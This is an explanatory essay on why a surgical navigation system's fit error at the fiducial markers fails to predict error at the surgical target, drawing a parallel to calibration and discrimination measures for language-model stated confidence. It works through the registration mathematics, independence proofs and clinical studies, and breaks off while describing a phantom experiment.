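# When a system's internal fit fails to predict its error where it matters: surgical navigation and AI confidence

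## Registration error and AI confidence: the basic measures

Image-guided surgery uses a scan of the patient, usually a CT or an MRI, as a map during the operation. An infrared camera or an electromagnetic field tracks a probe in the surgeon's hand, and a monitor shows the probe's tip as crosshairs on the scan. Labadie and Fitzpatrick, in *Image-Guided Surgery*, a textbook for ear, nose and throat surgeons, compare the technology to GPS, including its dangers. A surgeon can follow misplaced crosshairs and remove vital tissue, much as a driver can follow GPS over a mountain pass in bad weather.

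Before the surgeon can use the crosshairs, the computer has to align the scan with the patient, a step called registration. The monitor then typically shows how well the alignment fits, to a tenth of a millimeter. This number describes the fit only at the points the computer used to make the alignment. Suppose it is 0.6 mm instead of the usual 1.2 mm, and the surgeon is removing a tumor that lies against an artery. The artery is not one of those points, and Fitzpatrick (2015), in *Introduction to Fiducial Registration for Medical Applications*, tells surgeons never to take a low number as permission to cut a little closer.

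Taleb, Guigou and colleagues (2023), in *Image-to-Patient Registration in Computer-Assisted Surgery of Head and Neck*, put the largest acceptable error at 2 mm for stereotactic procedures, such as needle biopsies of the brain, and at 0.5 mm for cochlear implants. In the phantom test reported in *A markerless, real-time, augmented reality-based surgical navigation system for neurosurgical biopsies*, the StealthStation, a widely used navigation system, reported its own accuracy as anywhere from 0.5 to 2.5 mm. That 2 mm range is as large as the whole margin for a stereotactic procedure. According to Grauvogel, Engelskirchen and colleagues (2017), in *Navigation accuracy after automatic- and hybrid-surface registration*, surgeons routinely either touch known landmarks with the pointer and look at the screen, or rely on the accuracy that the system predicts for itself.

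Language models now give users a number with a similar use. A model can report 80% confidence in an answer, and the user has to decide whether to act on the answer or check it first.

### How the computer aligns the scan with the patient

Registration starts from fiducials, which are markers or landmarks that someone can locate both in the scan and on the patient. They may be screws in the skull, stickers on the skin, or anatomical points such as the tip of the nose and the corners of the eyes. An operator or a program marks each one in the scan. In the operating room, the surgeon touches the same points in the same order with the tracked probe. The computer then has two lists of coordinates, $x_1,\dots,x_N$ from the scan and $y_1,\dots,y_N$ from the room. Registration needs at least three points that do not all lie on one line.

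A skull does not stretch, so the computer may only rotate and shift the scan. Such a movement is called a rigid transformation, and it leaves the distance between every pair of points unchanged. The computer looks for the rotation $R$ and translation $t$ that minimize the sum of squared distances between each $Rx_i + t$ and its partner $y_i$. If the errors in locating the fiducials are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread at every fiducial and in every direction, this least-squares alignment is also the maximum-likelihood estimate.

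The calculation runs as follows.

1. Average the scan positions to get their center $\bar{x}$, and the room positions to get $\bar{y}$. Subtract each center from its own list. The best fit always makes the two centers coincide, as Queen's University's *Procrustes Method* explains, so after this step only the rotation is left to find.
2. Write the centered points as the columns of two matrices, $X$ and $Y$, and multiply to get the three-by-three matrix $XY^{T}$, which records how positions in one space vary with positions in the other. A standard factorization, the singular value decomposition, splits it into $U\Lambda V^{T}$. The best rotation is $R = VDU^{T}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1 and $\det(VU)$.
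3. Rotate the scan's center and see how far it still has to move: $t = \bar{y} - R\bar{x}$.

The last entry of $D$ is either +1 or −1, and it stops the algorithm from turning the patient into a mirror image. Fitzpatrick illustrates the danger with four fiducials that lie almost in a plane, with most of the measurement error perpendicular to it. A reflection through the plane can then fit the four points better than any rotation does, but it would send everything deep in the head to the wrong side of the plane, causing huge errors at the target. The algorithm therefore has to reject the reflection even when it fits better.

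Mathematicians and engineers published a dozen solutions to this problem between 1952 and 1991, and the procedure fits into six lines of code. The computer then applies the same $R$ and $t$ to everything else in the scan, so a tumor or artery at position $p$ in the scan should lie at $Rp + t$ in the room.

### Error at the fiducials and error at the target

Nobody locates a fiducial perfectly. The scan consists of small blocks (voxels) that blur a marker's edge, the tracker has errors of its own, skin moves, and the surgeon's hand is not quite steady. *Fiducial localization error* (FLE) is the error made in locating a fiducial. If $e$ is the vector from the true position to the measured one, its usual summary is a root mean square:

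$$\mathrm{FLE}^2 = E\left(\lVert e \rVert^2\right)$$

where $E$ stands for the average over many attempts. In any one operation FLE is unknown, because the true positions are unknown, and engineers estimate it by repeating the measurement. Averages of this kind describe scatter well. A systematic error, meaning one that shifts all the measurements together, is a different matter, since it can leave the fit unchanged.

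*Fiducial registration error* (FRE) is the root-mean-square distance that remains between matched fiducials after the alignment:

$$\mathrm{FRE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Rx_i + t - y_i\rVert^2}$$

The fit figure usually shown on the monitor is the root mean square distance between matched points. If four skull screws end up 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 mm from their matching points, the mean of the squared distances is 0.315 mm², and the monitor shows its square root, a reassuring 0.6 mm after rounding.

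*Target registration error* (TRE) is the distance after alignment between where the system places the target and where it is. For a target at $p$ in the scan whose true position in the room is $q$,

$$\mathrm{TRE}(p) = \lVert Rp + t - q\rVert$$

Each registration therefore has one FRE but a different TRE at every point in the head. A one-degree rotation error displaces a point 100 mm from the axis by about 1.7 mm and a point 10 mm away by less than 0.2 mm. *Digital 3D Technology in Pediatric Surgical Oncology*, an expert white paper, warns about this lever effect.

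The surgeon needs to know TRE at the artery, but computing it requires $q$, the artery's true position, which the navigation system can only estimate. As Taleb and colleagues point out, FRE is the only accuracy indicator that anyone can measure during registration itself. That is why navigation systems display it, but it does not make FRE a substitute for TRE. In *Fiducial registration error and target registration error are uncorrelated*, Fitzpatrick (2009) drew this conclusion for a system with a given level of random localization error.

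Researchers measure TRE at points whose positions they can check and which they leave out of the fit, often on a phantom (an artificial head or other test object). *A Dual-Modal Hybrid Marker for Automatic Registration and Coordinate Hand-Over*, a study of spinal navigation from October 2026, used five fiducials to compute the alignment and three separate targets to test it. The targets must be left out of the fit because the algorithm has already minimized the error at the points it uses. In neurosurgery, typical errors are 0.5 to 1 mm at the fiducials and 0.5 to 4 mm at targets, according to MPHY0026's *Point-Based Registration*, notes for a course at University College London. The same course's *Registration Metrics* tells students not to report FRE as "the accuracy of my system".

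Standard terms for these errors came late. The alignment problem had a general solution by 1966, yet for the next 25 years the error at the target received very little attention. People wrote of "shift" error, "angular" error, "distance" error or "alignment" error, without clear or consistent definitions. The three terms grew out of a project at Vanderbilt University, funded by Johnson & Johnson, where surgeons and engineers began work in 1988 on a navigation system that used markers implanted in bone. They aimed for a target error of 1 mm. An earlier system from Dartmouth had aimed for the same figure and reached 5 mm. Fitzpatrick recalls that the Vanderbilt group knew little more than how to minimize the fit error and that it was never zero. They published the phrase "target registration error" in 1992 and all three phrases together in 1993. The abbreviations followed in 1995 and 1996.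 Johnson & Johnson cancelled the product, called Acustar, six days after American regulators cleared it in December 1995, but the terms are still standard.

The display remained persuasive even when the terms were clear. Reviewing a later paper by the Vanderbilt group, the neurosurgeon Gene Barnett found crisp crosshairs and errors given in hundredths of a millimeter "seductive," and understood why surgeons "want to believe that what they see is what they get."

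### Calibration and discrimination

The language-model counterpart of the fit figure is *stated confidence*, the probability a model gives when asked how likely it is to be right or to succeed at a task. It is one form of *self-evaluation*, a model's judgment of its own answer or work before, during or after producing it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) separates stated confidence from the probability the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it writes, and from behavior such as hedging or declining to answer. These signals can disagree, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. Most users see only the text, so they have to rely on the model's stated confidence and its hedging.

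Checking these numbers takes two inputs per case: the confidence $p_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The outcome is easy to determine for multiple-choice questions or code with tests, but harder for an essay.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 0.7 are right. This is a property of a whole set of answers. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, a model that assigns 0.7 to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from the scores which answers are wrong. That requires *discrimination*, which is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the scores are overall. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on how models state confidence before and after reasoning,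 reports measures of both for this reason.

The usual measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between stated confidence and observed success across confidence bands. The researcher sorts $N$ answers into bands $B_1,\dots,B_M$, compares the share of successes in each band with the mean confidence there, and weights each gap by the number of answers in the band:

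$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The result depends somewhat on where the researcher draws the bands. The *Brier score* needs no bands. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

The common measure of discrimination is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes it as how often you would win a bet that, of one correct and one incorrect prediction drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that every success scores higher than every failure.

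AI agents tend to overestimate their success on long tasks. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, gives a confidence of 0.8 before each, and succeeds at four. All ten answers fall into one confidence band, with a mean confidence of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.4, so the ECE is 0.4. Each success adds $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ to the Brier sum and each failure adds $0.8^2 = 0.64$. The total is $4 \times 0.04 + 6 \times 0.64 = 4.0$, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.40. For AUROC, the successes and failures form $4 \times 6 = 24$ pairs. Every pair has tied confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5.

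*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score splits into calibration, resolution (how far success rates differ between confidence levels) and uncertainty, which depends only on the *base rate*, the share of cases that succeed. In the example, calibration contributes the squared gap, $0.4^2 = 0.16$, and uncertainty contributes $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$. Resolution lowers the score, but it is zero here because there is only one confidence level, so the total is again 0.40.

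Changing the stated numbers while keeping the same four successes shows how far the measures can come apart.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 on all ten tasks | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 on all ten tasks | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 on the four successes, 0.7 on the six failures | 0.46 | 0.30 | 1 |

The model that always reports 0.4 is perfectly calibrated because 0.4 is its base rate of success, but its user cannot tell from that number which tasks it got right, even with a record of its past work. The model that reports 0.9 or 0.7 has the worst ECE in the table, but it reports 0.9 for every success and 0.7 for every failure. Anyone with a record of its past work could learn to accept the 0.9s and check the 0.7s.

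Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize ranking or calibration. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC because the scale of stated confidence is often wrong even when the ranking is informative. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful in deployment because inflating every confidence by the same amount doesn't change the score. Their objection is reasonable when a user sees a single answer and has no record to compare it with, since the user then needs a stated confidence of 80% to mean an 80% chance of being correct. They also reviewed the public reports on nine recent model releases and found that none included calibration results.

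The surgeon's case is closer to the ranking problem. FRE is a distance, not a probability, so it has no ECE. But a surgeon who cuts closer because today's FRE is lower than usual is assuming that registrations with a low FRE tend to have a low TRE, which is an assumption about discrimination. A user who skips a check because a model reported a confidence of 0.9 rather than 0.7 is likewise assuming that the model's more confident answers tend to be correct more often. Both rely on a figure that the system computes about itself to predict the error in the case at hand.

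## Why fit at the fiducials is independent of error at the target

For a given system with a steady level of random localization error, FRE and TRE don't rise and fall together from one patient to the next, even though localization error causes both. Without it, both would be zero, and if every localization error doubled, both would double. But the least-squares alignment splits the localization errors into a part that moves the whole scan, including the target, and a part that remains as misfit at the fiducials. Knowing the size of the misfit doesn't help predict how far the target has moved.

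### The two formulas

Take $N$ fiducials in a fixed layout and imagine registering the same patient many times. With $\langle\ \rangle$ for the average over those registrations,

$$\langle \mathrm{FRE}^2\rangle = \left(1-\frac{2}{N}\right)\mathrm{FLE}^2$$

$$\langle \mathrm{TRE}^2(p)\rangle \approx \frac{\mathrm{FLE}^2}{N}\left[1+\frac{(d_1/f_1)^2+(d_2/f_2)^2+(d_3/f_3)^2}{3}\right]$$

FLE here combines the errors made in the scan and in the operating room. The fiducials have three principal axes, which are perpendicular lines through their center. Western University's course notes *Errors in Rigid Registration* describe these axes as those of an ellipsoid drawn around the fiducials. The distance $d_k$ is the target's distance from axis $k$, and $f_k$ is the root-mean-square distance of the fiducials from that axis.

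The TRE formula adds the mean-square target errors caused by a shift in the rigid alignment and by turns about three axes. The shift error is the average of $N$ localization errors, so its mean square is $\mathrm{FLE}^2/N$ everywhere in the head. The turn about axis $k$ has a mean-square angle of $\mathrm{FLE}^2/(3Nf_k^2)$, which falls as $f_k$ grows because markers farther from the axis constrain the angle more tightly. Each turn displaces the target by its angle times $d_k$.

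The position of the target and the layout of the markers appear only in the TRE formula. FRE depends only on FLE and the number of markers, a relationship Fitzpatrick calls "startlingly simple". The TRE formula was much harder to find. Fitzpatrick spent a sabbatical in 1991 trying to relate TRE to FLE, without success. In 1995 Fitzpatrick remembered perturbation theory and suggested it to two students, Jay West and Calvin Maurer. This technique from quantum physics keeps only the first-order effect of a small disturbance. They published the result in 1998, just ahead of a London laboratory working on the same problem.

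A surgeon who adds markers should expect a worse fit (higher FRE) but a better alignment (lower TRE). Taleb and colleagues point out that FRE rises because it is harder to make more markers all line up. Its root mean square is 0.58 of FLE with three markers, 0.82 with six and 0.95 with twenty. TRE falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of markers.

### Four markers on a square

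Suppose FLE is 1 mm and the four fiducials sit at the corners of a square with sides of 100 mm. Then $\langle\mathrm{FRE}^2\rangle = (1-\tfrac{2}{4})\times 1 = 0.5$ mm², so FRE is about 0.71 mm.

Two of the principal axes lie in the plane of the square, parallel to its sides, and the third runs through its center at right angles to the plane. Each corner is 50 mm from both axes in the plane. At the center of the square every $d_k$ is zero, so the mean-square TRE is $1/4$ mm² and TRE is 0.5 mm. For a target 150 mm straight below the center, the distance from the perpendicular axis is still zero, but the distance from each of the other two is 150 mm:

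$$\langle\mathrm{TRE}^2\rangle = \frac{1}{4}\left(1+\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{150^2}{50^2}+\frac{150^2}{50^2}\right)\right) = \frac{1}{4}(1+6) = 1.75\ \text{mm}^2$$

TRE at the target is 1.32 mm. If the square shrinks to 40 mm on a side, each corner is 20 mm from the axes in the plane, and the two ratios rise from 9 to 56.25. TRE at the same target rises to 3.1 mm, while FRE stays at 0.71 mm. The table also includes a long, narrow rectangle and a square with twice as many markers.

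| Layout (FLE 1 mm) | FRE | TRE at the center | TRE 150 mm below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four markers, 100 mm square | 0.71 mm | 0.50 mm | 1.32 mm |
| Four markers, 40 mm square | 0.71 mm | 0.50 mm | 3.10 mm |
| Four markers, 100 by 10 mm rectangle | 0.71 mm | 0.50 mm | 8.72 mm |
| Eight markers, two side by side at each corner of a 100 mm square | 0.87 mm | 0.35 mm | 0.94 mm |

The layout with the worst fit in the table has the smallest error at both targets. The rectangle performs poorly at the targets because its markers lie almost on a line, so little stops the scan from rotating about that line. In *Are fiducial registration error and target registration error correlated?*, Thompson, Dowrick and colleagues (2021) describe a teaching program in which students place markers on a picture of a head and watch FRE and TRE change. In that program, markers placed in a line can give a low FRE but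 extreme TRE values.

A flat marker layout is not a problem in itself. Fitzpatrick lists the belief that it is among the myths of the field and compares a square with a regular tetrahedron of the same edge length. The two give the same TRE for a target straight below the center. With 100 mm edges and a target 150 mm to the side, the square gives 1.17 mm and the tetrahedron 1.32 mm. The layout's effect on TRE depends on how far the markers spread from each axis. In 2001 the Vanderbilt group gave surgeons four rules that follow from the formula. The neurosurgeon Barnett summarized them as avoiding a line, using more markers, keeping them far apart and centering them on the target. A surgeon could break three of the four without changing the average FRE.

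### How the alignment splits the errors

The formulas describe averages, so they don't show whether a lower FRE than usual, with the same markers and equipment, goes with a lower TRE than usual. Suppose two markers sit on a straight rail and the computer can only slide the scan along it. If the localization errors are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the best-fitting slide is off by their average, $(e_1+e_2)/2$, and leaves a residual of half their difference, $(e_1-e_2)/2$, at each marker. Errors of +1 mm at both markers therefore give a perfect fit but an alignment that is 1 mm off, while errors of +1 mm and −1 mm give an exact alignment with a 1 mm residual at each marker.

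Each pair of errors is a point on a plot with $e_1$ across and $e_2$ up. The distance along the diagonal corresponds to the alignment error, and the distance away from the diagonal corresponds to the misfit. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, the points from many attempts form a round cloud, and a point's distance from the diagonal does not help predict how far along the diagonal it lies. For the same reason, the mean and variance of a sample from a normal distribution are independent.

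The argument depends on the errors being normally distributed. If each error could only be +1 mm or −1 mm, the cloud would be four points at the corners of a square, and a perfect fit would guarantee an alignment error of 1 mm.

A real registration has $3N$ error components, 12 for four fiducials, so the cloud has 12 dimensions instead of two. Some patterns of error look exactly like a small movement of the head. If the surgeon touches all four markers 1 mm too far to the left, the computer receives the same coordinates as it would from a head lying 1 mm further left. It moves the scan to match, and the fit is perfect, but the target is 1 mm off. There are six independent patterns of this kind, three shifts and three small turns. The other $3N-6$ components remain as residuals because removing them would require stretching or bending the skull, which a rigid transformation can't do.

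In symbols, let $e$ be the list of all $3N$ error components, and let $C$ be a matrix with six columns, one for each shift or turn. Then

$$e = Ca + r,\qquad a = C^{+}e,\qquad r = (I-CC^{+})\,e$$

where $C^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $C$, the matrix that performs the least-squares fit. The six numbers in $a$ describe how far the alignment is off. The displacement at the target is $Da$, where $D$ depends only on where the target is. FRE comes from the residuals alone, since $\mathrm{FRE}^2 = \lVert r\rVert^2/N$. If every component of $e$ is independent with the same variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance between $a$ and $r$ is

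$$\sigma^2\,C^{+}(I-CC^{+}) = \sigma^2\,(C^{+}-C^{+}CC^{+}) = 0$$

because $C^{+}CC^{+}=C^{+}$ for any matrix. When the errors are also normally distributed, zero covariance means full independence. These matrices make up most of the twelve lines of code in which Fitzpatrick computes both errors.

The FRE formula now follows by counting the components that are left. There are $3N-6$ of them, each with a variance of $\mathrm{FLE}^2/3$, so the squared residuals add up to $(N-2)\,\mathrm{FLE}^2$ on average. Dividing by $N$ gives $(1-2/N)\,\mathrm{FLE}^2$. The alignment uses up six dimensions for any layout of the markers, and the layout only determines which six.

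The argument is first-order because it treats the arc along which a rotation carries the target as a straight line. For the 100 mm square, a typical rotation about an axis in its plane is a third of a degree, so 150 mm away the arc and the line differ by a few thousandths of a millimeter.

Independence applies to every residual, including its direction, as well as to the average shown on the monitor. The largest residual, the median or any other combination therefore doesn't help predict error at the target, because all of them are functions of $r$, which is independent of $a$.

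### What a low reading means for one patient

Even with identical equipment and markers, FRE varies from one registration to the next. For the 100 mm square with an FLE of 1 mm, it falls between 0.37 and 1.02 mm in nine registrations out of ten. TRE varies too. The formula gives only its mean square, but *The distribution of target registration error in rigid-body point-based registration* (2001) extends the theory to the whole distribution. At the target 150 mm below the square, TRE is less than 1.1 mm in about half of all registrations and more than 2.3 mm in one in twenty. Those proportions are the same whether the monitor shows an FRE of 0.37 mm or 1.02 mm.

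It is easy to lose sight of this because a little algebra turns the two formulas into one that contains both FRE and TRE:

$$\langle\mathrm{TRE}^2(p)\rangle \approx \frac{\langle\mathrm{FRE}^2\rangle}{N-2}\left[1+\frac{(d_1/f_1)^2+(d_2/f_2)^2+(d_3/f_3)^2}{3}\right]$$

This relation holds for averages. An engineer can average FRE² over many registrations, work out FLE from it, and predict the system's typical TRE. It is a mistake to use the FRE from a single registration instead. A surgeon who did so would predict a TRE of 0.69 mm at the deep target from an FRE of 0.37 mm, and 1.9 mm from an FRE of 1.02 mm. The correct prediction in both cases is 1.32 mm. Fitzpatrick attributes the belief that FRE predicts TRE partly to plots of this relation, which look convincing but show means on both axes.

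### Error at the fiducials themselves

Some monitors also show the residual at each marker. On average, the alignment is worst in the part of the head where the markers match most closely.

At any one fiducial, the localization error is the sum of two pieces: the displacement that the faulty alignment causes at that spot, and the residual. The two pieces are independent and each averages to zero, so their mean squares add:

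$$\langle \mathrm{FRE}_i^2\rangle + \langle\mathrm{TRE}^2(x_i)\rangle = \mathrm{FLE}^2$$

Here $\mathrm{FRE}_i$ is the residual at fiducial $i$, and $\mathrm{TRE}(x_i)$ is the alignment error at the fiducial's true position and for tissue right beside it. Their expected squares add up to a fixed total, so a marker with a smaller expected residual has a larger expected error. In *Derivation of expected registration error for point-based rigid-body registration*, Fitzpatrick, West and Maurer (1998) called it surprising that accuracy is generally worst near the most closely aligned fiducials.

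The corners of a square are all alike, so each has a mean-square residual of 0.5 mm² and a mean-square error of 0.5 mm². A lopsided layout shows more clearly that a marker with a small residual can have a large error. Suppose three markers sit in a row, 30 mm apart, and a fourth is 120 mm from the middle one, at right angles to the row. With an FLE of 1 mm, the lone marker has a typical residual of 0.53 mm, the smallest of the four, and a typical error of 0.85 mm, the largest. The marker in the middle of the row has a residual of 0.84 mm and an error of 0.55 mm. The lone marker has the most influence on the angle of the scan. The computer can rotate the scan to match it without worsening the fit in the row much, so most of the mistake in locating that marker ends up in the alignment.

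These are expected values for a given layout. In any single registration, the residual at a marker is independent of the error beside it, as it is of the error anywhere else, so a low residual does not mean that the error nearby is larger.

The relation can also be misused. *Co-registration of glucose metabolism with positron emission tomography and vascularity*, a study of tumors in mice, subtracts FRE² from FLE² and reports the square root, about 0.25 mm, as the target error. The subtraction actually gives the mean-square error across all the markers. This estimate doesn't account for the tumor's position, and it would be much too low for a target well outside the markers.

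### What each proof assumes

In 2009, Fitzpatrick proved that, to first order, every measure of goodness of fit is statistically independent of TRE for a given system with a single level of normally distributed localization error. The proof does not cover the exact problem, in which rotation moves points along arcs, so Fitzpatrick simulated it with four fiducials on top of the head, a target near the base of the skull and an FLE of 1 mm. Over 100,000 registrations, the correlation between FRE and TRE was 0.004. Chance alone would typically produce about 0.003 in a sample of that size, so the result is indistinguishable from zero. The restriction to one level of error is essential, because pooling systems with low and high localization error can make FRE and TRE look correlated.

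Real localization errors vary more than the proof allows. Optical trackers locate a marker less precisely along the camera's line of sight than across it, by a factor of about three according to Thompson and colleagues, and some markers are harder to pinpoint than others. The rail example shows why this could matter. Suppose the second marker has three times the localization error of the first. The cloud of points is then a long ellipse at an angle to the diagonal, and the two distances are no longer independent. A large residual usually means that the second marker was far off, and half of that marker's error goes into the slide. The squared residual and the squared alignment error then have a correlation of 0.64.

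Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick (2011), in *General Approach to First-Order Error Prediction in Rigid Point Registration*, extended the theory to errors that differ between markers and between directions. They proved that fit at the fiducials is still independent of error at the target, to first order, under what they call ideal weighting. This method multiplies each residual by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix of that fiducial's localization error in the two spaces combined, then minimizes the sum of squares, so noisy markers and directions count for less. The weighting turns the elliptical cloud of errors back into a circular one, so the earlier argument applies.

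Commercial systems do not weight the markers, and the evidence for them comes from simulation. Danilchenko and Fitzpatrick generated random marker positions and localization errors, solved the exact problem, and found a negligible correlation between fit and target error, both with ideal weighting and with none. They concluded that no measure of fit gives useful information about how far the TRE in a given registration departs from its expected value. This is good evidence for the layouts and noise levels they sampled, but it is weaker than a proof, and the rail example shows that the rule can fail in an extreme case. One bad marker dominates both the fit and the target error when there are only two markers, but the effect apparently becomes too small to matter with more markers in three dimensions and moderate differences in noise.

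Thompson and colleagues got a similar result on a smaller scale. They ran 205 registrations with equal noise in all directions and 213 with three times as much noise in one direction as in the other two, and found no significant relation between FRE and TRE in either set. The expected TRE from the formula was significantly related to the actual TRE. This was a looser test than Fitzpatrick's because the noise level, the layout and the number of markers all varied between runs. That variation helps explain why the formula did well, since its estimate reflects how good the layout is, though not whether chance made a particular registration more or less accurate.

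Shamir and Joskowicz (2011), in *Geometrical analysis of registration errors in point-based rigid-body registration using invariants*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. To explain the low correlations that clinicians and theorists had already reported, they used classical invariant theory, the study of quantities that stay the same under a family of transformations. This let them define classes of localization error rather than start from one noise distribution. In the simplest example of such an invariance, adding the same small rigid movement to every localization error leaves FRE unchanged, while TRE can take a wide range of values. For the classes they consider realistic, Shamir and Joskowicz showed that FRE and TRE are uncorrelated regardless of the target's location, the number and layout of the fiducials, and the distribution of error magnitudes.

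This result is broader than Fitzpatrick's because it does not depend on how the error magnitudes are distributed. But it holds only inside the chosen classes, and being uncorrelated is weaker than being independent. Shamir and Joskowicz therefore ran simulations on clinical data with errors just outside those classes, and found a low correlation. They also showed that, for the same classes, the estimate from Fitzpatrick's TRE formula is uncorrelated with the actual TRE. Fitzpatrick told surgeons to stop using measures of fit to judge a registration. Shamir and Joskowicz gave correspondingly milder advice, writing that FRE and the formula "may not always be used as surrogates for the TRE."

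Bias also violates the assumptions, and its effect on the fit depends on whether it is the same everywhere. Franaszek and Cheok (2016), in *Optimization of Registration Performance Metrics*, measured a grid of 125 points in a space about 3 m across with three instruments at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They used subsets of the grid as fiducials and 16 other points as tests. The noise varied substantially from place to place, and one instrument had a large bias. Here the placement of the fiducials affected the fit figure, contrary to the formula. For most of their results they averaged 200 repeated measurements at each point, which removes most of the random noise, so the remaining fit error was probably mostly bias. A bias that differs between points distorts the shape of the grid, which a rigid transformation cannot correct.

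If a badly calibrated pointer adds the same offset to every marker, the error is a pure shift, one of the six patterns that the alignment absorbs completely. A common offset of 2 mm therefore moves the whole alignment by 2 mm and adds nothing to FRE. Thompson and colleagues added a random offset of up to half a pixel in each direction, common to all the markers, and ran 201 more registrations. The average TRE was higher than without the offset, and FRE stayed about the same. This result is weaker evidence than the geometry, because the offset was small compared with the random noise, which had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 5 pixels, so the difference in TRE may be partly due to chance.

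## What measurements on patients and phantoms show

Fitzpatrick's independence proof assumes that localization error is normally distributed and that its level is constant. Conditions in operating rooms are less uniform, because skin slides over bone and the noise level differs between patients. Only measurements can show how reliably a low fit figure indicates a small error under those conditions. In the studies so far it has been a poor indicator, although most of them are small and some of their correlations are less certain than the published p-values suggest.

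### Landmarks held out in twelve brain operations

Researchers can rarely check the true position of a tumor deep in a patient's brain, so Shamir, Joskowicz and colleagues (2009), in *Localization and registration accuracy in image guided neurosurgery*, used the landmarks as targets. For twelve randomly chosen brain-surgery patients, a neurosurgeon marked each landmark on the MRI and touched the same landmark on the patient with a tracked pointer. The researchers then set one landmark aside as the target, computed the alignment from the others, and measured the distance between the target's two positions after alignment. They did this for 612 scenarios, an average of 51 per patient.

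FRE averaged 3.9 mm and TRE 4.1 mm, so FRE was about right on average, but it was a poor guide to TRE in individual scenarios. The correlation between them was 0.19, which means that FRE accounted for less than 4% of the variation in TRE. The two differed by 1.3 mm on average and by 5.5 mm in the worst scenario. TRE had a standard deviation of 1.6 mm, so if its spread was roughly normal, someone who ignored FRE and guessed 4.1 mm every time would also have been wrong by about 1.3 mm on average.

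Shamir and colleagues also tested the estimate from Fitzpatrick's TRE formula. Its correlation with the measured TRE was 0.37, which explains about 14% of the variation, and it was off by as much as 7.3 mm. One likely reason for the modest result is that the formula assumes a single FLE value, whereas in these patients FLE ranged from 0.5 to 2.0 mm on the MRI and from 1.6 to 3.0 mm on the patient.

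A held-out landmark is an imperfect target because the surgeon also makes an error in locating it. Suppose four landmarks sit on a straight rail, as in the earlier example, and the surgeon locates three of them perfectly and the fourth 3 mm off. With the fourth as the target, the other three fit perfectly and the alignment is exact, but the measured error is 3 mm. With any of the others as the target, the fit figure is 1.4 mm and the measured error is 1 mm. Landmarks of uneven quality therefore lower the correlation between fit and measured error, because the best fit occurs with the largest measured error.

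Error in locating the target landmark also adds scatter, which weakens any correlation. If the localization errors were in the middle of the reported ranges, it accounted for about a third of the mean-square TRE. A rough correction for this raises the correlation from 0.19 to about 0.3, which is still low.

Differences between patients, however, tend to make FRE and TRE correlate, since a patient whose landmarks are hard to locate tends to have high values of both. Differences in equipment have the same effect. In *A Constraint-Driven Automated Framework for Optimizing Multi-Tool Fiducial Configurations in Surgical Navigation*, a 2026 bench test of ten tracking tools, average FRE and average TRE both closely followed the same predicted ranking.

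The 612 scenarios are also far from independent. Two scenarios from the same patient can share most of their landmarks and the surgeon's errors in locating them. The 95% confidence interval around 0.19 would run from 0.11 to 0.27 with 612 independent observations, and from −0.43 to 0.69 with twelve. The real uncertainty lies somewhere between the two.

### The accuracy that a navigation system displays

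Mongen and Willems (2019), in *Current accuracy of surface matching compared to adhesive markers in patient-to-image registration*, compared the StealthStation's estimate of its own accuracy with the error measured at an extra adhesive marker. They put this marker on the scalp near the planned opening and left it out of the fit. In seven patients, the estimate accounted for 4% of the variation in the measured error, which could easily arise by chance (p = 0.67).

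Seven patients are too few to rule out even a strong correlation. In a sample that small, a correlation of 0.2, which explains 4% of the variance, has a 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.83. The result is more credible because Mongen and Willems cite six earlier studies that also found no correlation, three for systems' own estimates and three for the root-mean-square error. They acknowledge that skin moves under the pointer and that one marker on the scalp can't represent the whole head.

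They also tested a feature meant to improve the alignment. The Curve, a navigation system from Brainlab, can align the scan by surface matching, in which the surgeon digitizes points all over the skin and the computer fits them to the surface in the scan. The surgeon can then refine the match with a second set of points. In all four patients who had this refinement, the error at the target marker grew, by 1.0 mm on average (p = 0.06).

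A catheter gives a more direct test, because a surgeon steers it to a planned point inside the brain and researchers can measure where its tip ended up. *Target and trajectory clinical application accuracy in neuronavigation* (Shamir, Joskowicz and colleagues, 2011) reports these measurements for 15 consecutive patients. On average, the error at the tip differed by 4.9 mm from the error the navigation system had reported, with a standard deviation of 4.8 mm. Registration probably accounts for only part of that gap, since a catheter can bend and the brain can shift once the surgeon opens the skull.

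The phantom test in *A markerless, real-time, augmented reality-based surgical navigation system for neurosurgical biopsies* removes those complications. The researchers 3D-printed a head with 51 conical holes, each shaped to hold the navigation pointer with its tip 20 mm below the surface. One of them traced the pointer over the printed skin instead of matching markers, and the StealthStation fitted the trace to the surface in a CT scan. The researcher kept tracing until the displayed figure reached a chosen value, and started over if it dropped too low. The team then placed the pointer in every hole three times and recorded how far its tip was from the planned path.

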